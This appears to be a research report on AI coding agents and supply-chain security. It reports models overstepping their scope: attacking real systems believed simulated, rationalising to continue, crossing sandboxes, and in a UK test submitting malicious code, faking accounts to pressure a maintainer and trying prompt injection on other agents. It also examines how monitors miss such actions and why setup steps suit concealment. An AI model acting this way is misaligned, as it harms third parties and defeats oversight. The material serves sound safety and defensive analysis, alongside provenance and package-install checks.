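By 31 August, Anthropic blamed the models' reasoning as well as the operational failure (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Its full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. In it, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this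 could cause harm.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases (1%). This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to say whether each result was a sign of a real system and the original model did not. The original model had not addressed that question in 27% of cases. But it had described the results as part of the simulation in the other 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the copies' answers.

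The bias seems to have grown as the model worked. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

Anthropic also reran the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had read, a method called resampling.

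| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real internet, added as the model was about to commit to its plan | The model said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, as before |
| A line stating that the host was on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns |
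| A reminder of which systems were in scope, placed last | The model stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, placed three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | The model never stopped |

The model's stated belief changed far more easily than its behaviour. The belief still had some effect, since an explicit statement that the host was real kept the model from using its original route. The reminder's effect faded quickly, which is a reason to be wary of relying on instructions given at the start of a long setup. However, these reruns began near harmful actions the model had already been taking, and Anthropic thinks this momentum contributed to the result.

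When the model conceded that its actions might do some harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The September explanation fits this evidence better than the July explanation but does not replace the earlier one. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

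One reason for optimism in July was that an internal research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in the models' training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

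### Would monitoring have caught the attack?

The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general products. Anthropic later tested whether these would have helped, and found that Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. The model often tried to get around blocks, but only with fairly simple changes, so Anthropic thinks the classifier would have stopped it. The same classifier would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions.

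A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did much worse, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A model's explanation can therefore make its actions harder to catch even if the model is not trying to mislead anyone.

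These percentages don't measure how often monitoring would catch a harmful setup step in ordinary work, because the model was openly carrying out an attack and a monitor had hundreds of suspicious actions to find. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped the session within the first 7,000 tokens (small units of text), probably because the instructions described an attack. A single harmful installation during an ordinary setup would give a monitor much less evidence.

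### Similar behaviour in other tests

Mythos 5 also took harmful actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried prompt injection against other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The submission was not a setup step, but if the maintainer had accepted it, people who later installed the project could have received the malicious code.

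*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this run for AISI and then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four models. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

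Anthropic's replication gave much higher rates for the same newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, whereas the AISI figures cover only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Another Anthropic simulation, closer to ordinary setup work, gave models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70% in this simulation, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications. The rates are weak evidence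 of how often models cross boundaries in normal work, where most tasks have a permitted solution.

### METR's investigation

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that METR will have wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The investigation covers a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

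METR had apparently not published its findings by early December, but it published two other assessments of Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

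METR has not yet reported on the PyPI incident, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model. Anthropic has published a transcript of the run, so outsiders can check its account of what the model did and wrote, but not its resampling results. AISI also found biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but in a different incident, and AISI and Anthropic shared their findings as they worked.

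### Deceived, overstepping or concealing

An agent can cause harm during setup in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- *Deceived*: someone else's text or package misleads the agent, and it takes a harmful step for a normal one. This happened to the agents that installed Bagmar and Saraf's wrong packages.
- *Overstepping*: the agent pursues its user's task by means that the user did not allow.
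- *Concealing*: the agent has a harmful aim and disguises a step so that its user will not notice.

Mythos 5 overstepped, though it was partly deceived, because Anthropic had wrongly told it that there was no internet access. A deceived agent should change course when it learns the truth, but Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

In one of the other incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real, treating the attack as authorised. Signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but it mostly stopped when a notice prohibited access.

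Some overstepping happens because an agent has no way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end its task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun that started when its target went offline. Having a way to quit would not give an agent with a hidden aim a reason to stop.

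Mythos 5 deceived outsiders. Its package misled whoever installed it, and its fake accounts were meant to mislead the maintainer. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour in the AISI test as "severe overreach and dishonesty". But deceiving outsiders does not show that the model also hid its actions from the user. In the PyPI incident, it set out its plan in reasoning that Anthropic could read, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

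Two results leave some doubt about whether the model was fully candid. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity also detected signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which it called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that these signs may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Neither result suggests an aim beyond completing the task.

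Anthropic says it had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. In its examples, Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. The credential search resembles what many malicious install scripts do, but neither example is an unrequested installation or configuration change.

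Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system-card addendum reporting that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. The belief that Mythos 5 used to justify its attack can therefore also arise during real work. The figure does not measure how often models act harmfully because of that belief.

None of these reports describes an agent that hid a harmful aim behind a setup step in ordinary use. Anthropic considers even overstepping of this kind unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But it was looking for unexpected internet access, mainly in its own tests and training, so it could not have found a disguised installation on a customer's machine.

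### Why setup would suit concealment

An agent that wanted to hide a harmful action could do so more easily during setup. It could have legitimate reasons to need administrator rights and network access, and it might run more than a hundred commands, so one more would not look out of place. The user may also have approved the whole task in advance.

Software or settings added during setup may also take effect only when someone next starts a program or opens the project. By then the agent may have reported success and ended its session, and the user may not connect the effects to the setup.

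A harmful step could also look like one of the mistakes or odd repairs that agents routinely make, so a reviewer who found it might not be able to tell whether the agent intended the harm.

Setup also has disadvantages for an agent trying to hide harm. The commands usually remain in the session's record, and any packages the agent adds may appear in the manifest or lockfile, where a reviewer can later find them. Some harnesses, including Claude Code in auto mode, also scrutinize packages the agent chose more than those the project declared.

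## What can provenance prove about a package or an instruction?

Provenance can show where a package came from, no matter who chose it. Checking it would have exposed the malicious axios releases, which lacked the provenance record that real ones carried. The same check would have passed the malicious TanStack releases six weeks later, because the attacker had taken over the project's own build process. Setup instructions usually have no provenance, and even a signed README could contain a harmful step.

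### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash in a lockfile shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, but not who made the file.

A signature also identifies the signer. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. npm signs the packages in its registry, including malicious ones, so a valid registry signature shows only that a file is the one npm accepted.

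An attestation is a signed statement of provenance. It records which repository a package came from and which automated process built it. GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023) and GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* describe how npm's version works:

1. The build service, such as GitHub Actions, issues a signed token that identifies the repository and the job.
2. The job sends the token to Sigstore, a public service for signing software, and receives a signing certificate containing those details.
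3. The job uploads the package to npm with the signed attestation.
4. npm checks that the repository named in the package's manifest matches the one in the certificate. It then signs a second attestation saying that it accepted this version, and a public log keeps proof of it.
5. A user's copy of npm can later check that the attestations match the name and version of the installed package.

The fourth step stops a publisher from claiming someone else's repository as the source, but anyone can still publish a harmful package from their own repository.

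SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, grades how much protection a build process offers. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing keys. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to the SLSA project's post on the TanStack attack (2026).

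### Trusted publishing

With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file, the file that defines an automated job, may publish a package. When the job runs, npm exchanges the job's identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the maintainer no longer has to store a long-lived credential that someone could steal. npm has offered this to everyone since July 2025, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that packages published this way get provenance automatically unless the maintainer opts out.

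Trusted publishing gives incomplete protection if npm still accepts older credentials for the same package. Axios was already releasing its 1.x versions through a verified automated process, but the attacker could still publish by hand. *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, a post by Commit, a company that scores packages, recommends trusted publishing as the best defence against the kind of theft that hit axios.

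npm plans to close much of this gap. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor authentication. Projects can already switch to tokens that only submit a release for review, which a maintainer then has to approve with two-factor authentication. Approval also has to wait for a malware scan to finish, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

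### How many packages have provenance, and who checks it?

The available figures on provenance adoption are small or old. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* reports that over 16,000 npm packages had published with provenance. The post's example is a package version from 2024, so the figure is probably about two years old. It is a small share of npm's millions of packages, but the popular ones matter most because far more projects install them.

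Ledger's *Package attestation*, a guide for developers, includes a sample check in which all 1,267 packages had valid registry signatures but only 74 (6%) had verified attestations. Commit looked at the 27 most downloaded npm packages in May 2026 and concluded that about half did not use trusted publishing. Commit appears to have treated provenance as evidence of trusted publishing. Packages can have provenance without using trusted publishing, so the share that use it may be even lower.

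npm does not check attestations as part of an ordinary install. The user has to run a separate command, and npm's *Verifying registry signatures* lists installing the dependencies as something to do first. As Ledger warns, any install scripts have already run by then. This is the same weakness as an agent's install-then-flag warning. Because npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, a user who runs the check before starting the program now has a better chance of catching a problem in time.

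pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, can refuse a new version that lacks an attestation if earlier versions had one. This would suit a case like axios. It cannot help with a package that never had attestations, and it compares test releases only with other test releases.

Agents do not fill the gap. Bagmar and Saraf report that no coding agent uses Sigstore before it runs a pip install.

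### An attested package against the three properties

Sigstore's post demonstrates verification with semver, a small npm package for comparing version numbers. Suppose a harness checked semver's attestations before an agent installed it, and everything matched.

The attestation and npm's signature would be strong evidence that the package is authentic. The attestation would show that it came from npm's own semver repository, and the signature would show that the registry accepted it. But the harness has to know which repository to expect, so Sigstore's verification tool, cosign, requires the user to supply a policy. Without one, the check shows only that the package came from some repository.

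The attestation would prove that the package is semver, but not that the project needs semver. If the README named the wrong package, that package could pass every check too. A careful reader might be suspicious of an unfamiliar repository owner, but a harness would need some other record of what the developer wanted.

The attestation doesn't show that a package is safe, because it contains no list of vulnerabilities. A vulnerable release and the release that fixes it can have equally valid attestations, so the harness would have to consult a vulnerability database to tell them apart.

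Provenance can therefore prove at most one of the three properties. The next table applies this reasoning to different attacks. It assumes the installer makes each check before any code runs and refuses packages that fail.

| Attack | Hash in a lockfile | Registry signature | Provenance from the expected repository | Trusted publishing, with older credentials disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file after publication | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
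| Typosquat | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the checker knows the intended project | No effect |
| Dependency confusion | Stops it if the lockfile records the private package | No effect | Stops it if the private package has provenance | No effect |
| Stolen publishing credential | Protects users who keep the old version | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hijacked build process | Protects users who keep the old version | No effect | No effect | No effect |
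| Malicious maintainer | Protects users who keep the old version | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Known vulnerable version | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Harmful instruction in a README | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A lockfile protects well against hijacked packages because most of them reach users as new versions, and the lockfile keeps a project on the version it already recorded. That protection ends when someone updates the lockfile, and it doesn't cover a project adding the package for the first time, which has no earlier version to keep.

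### TanStack's valid provenance

According to the SLSA project's account of the May 2026 attack, malicious code from an outside contribution got into a storage area that TanStack's genuine release job later used. When that job ran, the code took the job's identity token and used it to publish.

The resulting attestations were valid and named the correct build service, repository, workflow and branch, so a user who compared these details with the expected values would have found nothing wrong. The attestations recorded where the build ran, but could not show that an attacker's code was running there too.

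Several reports said the packages had Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this and argues that a real Level 3 service would have prevented the attack by keeping builds from altering each other's stored files. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its rules do forbid such changes. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, report that GitHub has since made the storage for these files read-only for jobs that untrusted contributions can trigger.

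Level 3 protects only the step from source code to package, so it does not help if the source code is already malicious. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow, which means trusting whoever controls that workflow.

Both jobs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests had caught a problem, but this clue was outside the attestations. The SLSA project says that an alert for packages published during failed jobs could have detected the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools do not check whether a job succeeded. The project also suggests having independent groups build the same source on their own systems. If the builds are reproducible, a package that an attacker altered during the build would differ from theirs.

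Three weeks later, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing the Miasma worm, again with valid provenance. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a maintainer's compromised account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the repository. The provenance recorded the branch, but npm accepted the packages because it did not require releases to come from the main branch. Such a requirement could have caught this attack, though not the one on TanStack.

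*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. Bagmar and Saraf describe a similar attack on Ultralytics, a PyPI package with 8.9 million monthly downloads. The attacker used a proposed README change to make the project's automated workflow release malware.

Valid provenance is still useful after an attack because it points investigators to the build process or the repository. But as more projects adopt trusted publishing, attackers have more reason to target builds and repositories instead of stealing credentials.

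### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed that an attacker could have used trusted publishing to release new versions of other people's packages without stealing anything. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, but npm identified a trusted repository by its address, which is the owner's name and the repository's name. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old address and gain permission to publish.

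*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or an average of roughly 670 each. The typical package was therefore obscure, probably because the flaw affected only unused settings. npm ignored the permanent number only until the repository first published the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

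Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and repositories. The resulting release had a valid attestation naming the new owner's repository. That repository had the same address the original maintainer had once given npm, so a user who checked the address could have seen a match, and only the permanent number would have revealed the change.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six follow-up messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new trusted publishing setting would expire unless the project used it to publish within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity.

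GitHub's statement does not make clear whether settings that projects had already used were tied to a permanent identity before the change. The account in The Hacker News suggests they were. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw before GitHub fixed it.

Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates about 70 a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting indirect dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do encounter such packages, though an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

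### Would signed instructions help?

README files, skills and llms.txt files usually have no verified author. A repository's history shows which account changed each line of a README, but an agent that opens the file sees only the text.

A signature on a skill would show which account published it and that nobody had altered it since. Signatures would also make it easier to remove everything from one malicious publisher. But a signature from an unknown publisher is little reason to trust a skill.

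The signature would also cover only the skill's own files, not the editable web pages that many ClawHub attackers linked to. Ordinary documentation has the same problem. Kao and colleagues found that agents followed links in README files and carried out instructions on the linked pages.

Even an honest and well-known author can publish a dangerous instruction. One of the llms.txt files that named an unregistered package belonged to Clerk, a company that makes login tools, according to a passage from the researchers that a reader posted below Schneier's article. Even if Clerk had validly signed the file, including its install command, a stranger could still have registered the package name.

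The agent also has to judge whether the author has authority over the requested action. A library's authors are entitled to say which packages the library needs, but they have no authority over a user's private files. An agent should therefore refuse an instruction in a README to upload those files, no matter who signed the README.

Version 1.2 of SLSA can record whether a change to a repository went through the required review. The record could cover changes to a README as well as code. But it does not show that the reviewer noticed a harmful instruction, and none of the readers in Kao and colleagues' study noticed one.

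### Ranking sources by trust

Bagmar and Saraf propose that agents and package managers rank the places a package can come from and respond accordingly.

| Source of the package | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Install, and warn about known vulnerabilities |
| PyPI's separate registry for testing | Warn |
| A private registry that is already configured | Install without a warning |
| An unknown registry | Block until the user confirms |
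| Any source without an encrypted connection | Block |

Packages from outside the default registry would also be checked for their provenance, age, downloads and maintainers' history. Bagmar and Saraf say that no agent or package manager has such a ranking built in. They also want registries to offer a reputation service that agents can query before installing, much as browsers check lists of dangerous websites.

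The ranking targets a real weakness in agents, which often miss untrusted sources. But it would have let through the fake torchtriton package and the malicious LiteLLM releases, all of which came from PyPI. Only the user or the user's company should be able to add a private registry. If a project's own files can add one, an attacker who edits those files can move a malicious registry from the fourth row to the third.

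Instructions are harder to rank. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses never act automatically on program output that suggests installing something. Their agents already refused such a suggestion, but often trusted a README. Kao and colleagues attribute this trust to the task itself, because an agent reads the README as part of the installation it was asked to do, so whatever the file contains seems relevant.

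Setup depends on following the README, so a ranking of instruction sources by authority could vary with the action. For example, a README might be enough authority to install a package from the usual registry, but not to add a new registry or send a file elsewhere.

### Tracking where text came from

To apply a ranking like this, a harness has to track which text led to each action. Current harnesses do this only roughly. Codex labels a file's text as tool output regardless of who wrote it, while Claude Code's auto mode separates packages the project declared from ones the agent chose.

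A more thorough system would label each package name and registry address with its origin and keep the label throughout the session. An address that first appeared in a README could then never be mistaken for the user's own choice. This is difficult because models rewrite what they read. When Sonnet 4.6 rewrote a manifest in Copilot CLI, for example, each line might have come from the README, the old manifest or the model's memory, and the harness would have had to determine which.

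Models can do some provenance tracking themselves. When an error message recommended an unrelated package, Bagmar and Saraf's automatic check missed it because the package existed on PyPI. The agents instead compared the message with the project's other files, which works only if the attacker did not write those files too.

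## Which checks before an install work, and what do they cost?

No single check before an install stops every known attack. Waiting a day after each release before installing it would have kept out the malicious releases of axios and LiteLLM, but not a malicious package with a misspelled name that has been on PyPI for months. A check on names and sources can catch the misspelled package but would probably let both hijacked releases through. Blocking install scripts works only against code that runs during installation. Approval by a second model is also limited. Claude Code's rules, for example, let an agent install whatever the project's manifest lists.

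### Blocking install scripts

In July 2026, npm 12 stopped automatically running dependencies' install scripts, fetching Git dependencies, and downloading dependencies from arbitrary web addresses, according to GitHub. A project can turn each of these back on.

npm 12 also skips automatic builds unless the project allows them. Earlier versions compiled a package automatically if it contained a certain build file, even if it listed no install script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, a post for the security company Socket, reports that some waves of the Miasma worm used such a file to run code. Scanners that checked only the listed scripts missed it.

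Other package managers made this change earlier. pnpm 10 stopped running dependencies' scripts by default on 7 January 2025, eighteen months before npm, according to Stephane Robert's blog, which took the dates from npm's registry. Many npm users may not have the new default yet, because npm usually comes with Node. In July, the npm team hoped to add npm 12 to Node 24 and 26 rather than wait for Node 27.

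Requiring approval for install scripts affects few packages. Only about 2% of npm packages had an install script when Zahan and colleagues counted them, but some of those are popular. Gooding lists bcrypt, sharp and the browser-testing tools Playwright and Cypress among the packages that need approval. When npm skips a script, it prints a warning and completes the installation. If the skipped script was meant to compile a component, the program fails later, when it tries to load it. Teams can set npm to stop the installation with an error instead.

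A late failure is awkward for an agent because the warning may be many commands back. Approving the script is often the right repair, and an agent may do this as readily as any other repair, though it would have little information for judging whether the script is safe. npm's approval command shows which packages have scripts and what command each one runs, but not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the network. A contributor has proposed adding these details and marking scripts that have changed since the last approval.

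Gooding says the new default protects against compromised versions of packages the user has not approved. A compromised version of an approved package could therefore still be dangerous.

Code that runs when someone first uses a package is the largest remaining gap. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which have more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the code changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded it. Blocking install scripts would not have prevented the attack, because the code ran when an app loaded it, not during installation.

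Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, so the new default addresses the usual method. But attackers chose that method while npm still allowed it, and they could move their code into the package's main module, which an agent loads when it tests its setup.

### Waiting before accepting a new release

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release before it reaches the user. pnpm 11, released in April 2026, by default ignores any version less than a day old, according to *pnpm 11.0* by Kochan, its lead maintainer. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but it is off by default. Python users can set a wait in pip or in uv, another package manager. PyPI advises setting one for the whole machine and gives three days as an example.

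GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates to projects, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so it doesn't protect an agent that runs an install command.

The table compares the usual waits with how long malicious packages stayed available. Telnyx is a Python package that attackers hijacked in the same campaign as LiteLLM.

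| Case | Time available | Shortest usual wait that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | One day |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | One day |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | One day |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | One day |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Seven days |
| Malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 (Ohm and colleagues) | Median 67 days | None, for most of them |

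Wider reviews show a similar pattern. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. GitHub refers to a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that a wait could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases. When pnpm introduced its optional wait, it wrote that registries usually remove such versions within an hour, but the four hijacked releases in the table lasted two to four hours.

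These reviews cover attacks that became well known, mostly on popular packages, where people discover them fastest. A typosquat that few people install can go undetected for longer than any practical wait. Waiting does help if someone has only just registered the wrong name. In the test of llms.txt files, a company's machine ran one of the researchers' packages within an hour, and a one-day wait would have prevented that.

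Waiting also relies on other people installing the release sooner and reporting problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If everyone had waited a day, fewer people would have been able to notice the problem. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so attacks would still be discovered, but it could take longer.

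Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* warns that attackers may delay the harmful behaviour until the waiting period is over, and that code that does not run on installation takes longer to discover. Blocking install scripts could therefore make waiting less effective, because attackers may respond by hiding their code elsewhere in the package, and malicious releases may then stay available for longer.

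The main objection to waiting is that it also delays security fixes, which are new releases too. Some tools make exceptions for them. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and pnpm's command for repairing vulnerabilities exempts the fixed versions from the wait.

These exceptions work only if the tool knows that a release fixes a vulnerability. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 332 Java package fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them as fixes. Of these, 271 came out before the vulnerability appeared in the US government's public database. A tool would treat such a release as an ordinary update and make the user wait.

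The extra delay is small compared with how long most projects take to update. In the same study, projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a patched release, so a three-day wait would add less than 3%. The wait matters more to projects that take every release on the day it appears, but those projects are also the most exposed to hijacked releases. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack did not pin a version and took the newest one.

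Waiting can also break a build. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an automatic build that failed because pnpm refused a version of caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency, that was published less than five hours earlier. That package gets a new version almost every day. A user can fix this by exempting the package or setting the wait to zero, and an agent under pressure to finish might well choose the second.

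A default wait covers projects that would never set one themselves or would set it incorrectly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, before Dependabot introduced its three-day default. Only 135 (9%) had adopted a wait by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. A warning from an automatic checking tool had triggered 43 of the 75 adoptions whose only known motive was security. Another repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its wait had no effect.

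### Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install check

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that makes Claude Code pause before it runs a pip install command. The program applies seven tests:

| Test | What triggers a block |
|---|---|
| Name | The name differs from a popular package's name by one letter, two swapped letters or punctuation |
| Existence | PyPI has no package with that name |
| Age | The package first appeared less than 30 days ago |
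| Source | The command uses a registry outside PyPI and its test registry, or turns off the check of a registry's identity |
| Requirements file | The file contains a registry address that is not visible in the command, or a vulnerable version |
| Configuration | The command points pip to a different configuration file |
| Version | A public database lists a vulnerability in the requested version, and a fixed version exists |

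A single hit blocks the command. The agent receives the reasons and can correct the command or tell the user.

Bagmar and Saraf ran the check on eleven of their twelve projects, leaving out a file with 377 misspelled packages. It caught the fault in ten, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed only the package recommended in the error message, which every agent had rejected.

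Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the check and the models each catch problems the other misses. But their comparison uses the best pairing of harness and model for each project. For Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the check would add little except on vulnerable versions, but it would add much more in Codex or Cursor.

The result of ten out of eleven is weak evidence of how well the check would catch new attacks. Bagmar and Saraf caution that they tested it on the cases they had built it to catch, which measures "construction rather than generalization". They also did not test it against an attacker who knows about the check and rewrites the documentation to evade it.

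The program also misses some installs. It examines pip install commands, including those run through uv, but other uv commands install a project's dependencies without naming any package. Bagmar and Saraf say that a version for real use should examine the full list of packages after the package manager has resolved it. That list would also include indirect dependencies, such as the typosquat that the axios attacker added.

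A hijacked release of a well-known package would probably pass all seven tests. LiteLLM, for example, had the right name, came from PyPI and was well over 30 days old. The age test uses the date the package first appeared, not the release date of the requested version. A waiting period fills this gap because it applies to each release.

To estimate the rate of false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source tests on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The tests flagged five (0.5%). Each has a name that differs by one letter from the name of another genuine package, as tomli does from toml.

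In practice, the check would raise more alarms than this estimate, which leaves out the age and version tests. New or obscure packages are more likely to trigger the age test than the most popular ones. Installing from a company's private registry or from PyTorch's own registry would trigger the source test until someone marked that registry as trusted. The address of PyTorch's registry appears in over 10,000 requirements files on GitHub. Warnings about vulnerable versions would be correct but common, since Bagmar and Saraf estimate that about 155,000 repositories specify a vulnerable version of one of just 20 Python packages.

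### Automatic approval in coding agents

Coding agents increasingly use a second model to approve actions, partly because people asked to approve many commands stop reading them. Products differ in how this model handles installs.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objected in March that Claude Code's standing permission to install declared dependencies gives no protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM the same morning. If the manifest does not pin a version, the agent installs the newest release, and a classifier rule allows this. Anthropic's current rules still include that permission.

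Other rules cover where packages come from. The classifier blocks an install that bypasses a company's internal registry, but only if the user has listed that registry in the settings or mentioned it in the conversation. It also blocks changing a registry address to an outside server that does not fit the task. These rules apply to what the agent does, but the agent changes nothing when it installs from a project requirements file that already contains a registry address.

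In the wording that Willison quoted, the classifier also trusted the repository in which the session began, but blocked running or installing code from a repository that the agent had copied earlier in the session. It should therefore block the installation if a developer asks Claude to copy a malicious project and set it up, but may allow it if the developer copies the same project by hand and starts Claude inside it.

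With npm 12, the same wording would make an agent lose automatic permission for its next install after it approved a script, because approving a script edits the manifest. This seems useful, since the classifier would then review the agent's own approval.

In Codex, an install that downloads packages needs approval by default. A reviewing agent can give that approval in place of the user, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent considers only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the user has already allowed network access, an ordinary install can run without review.

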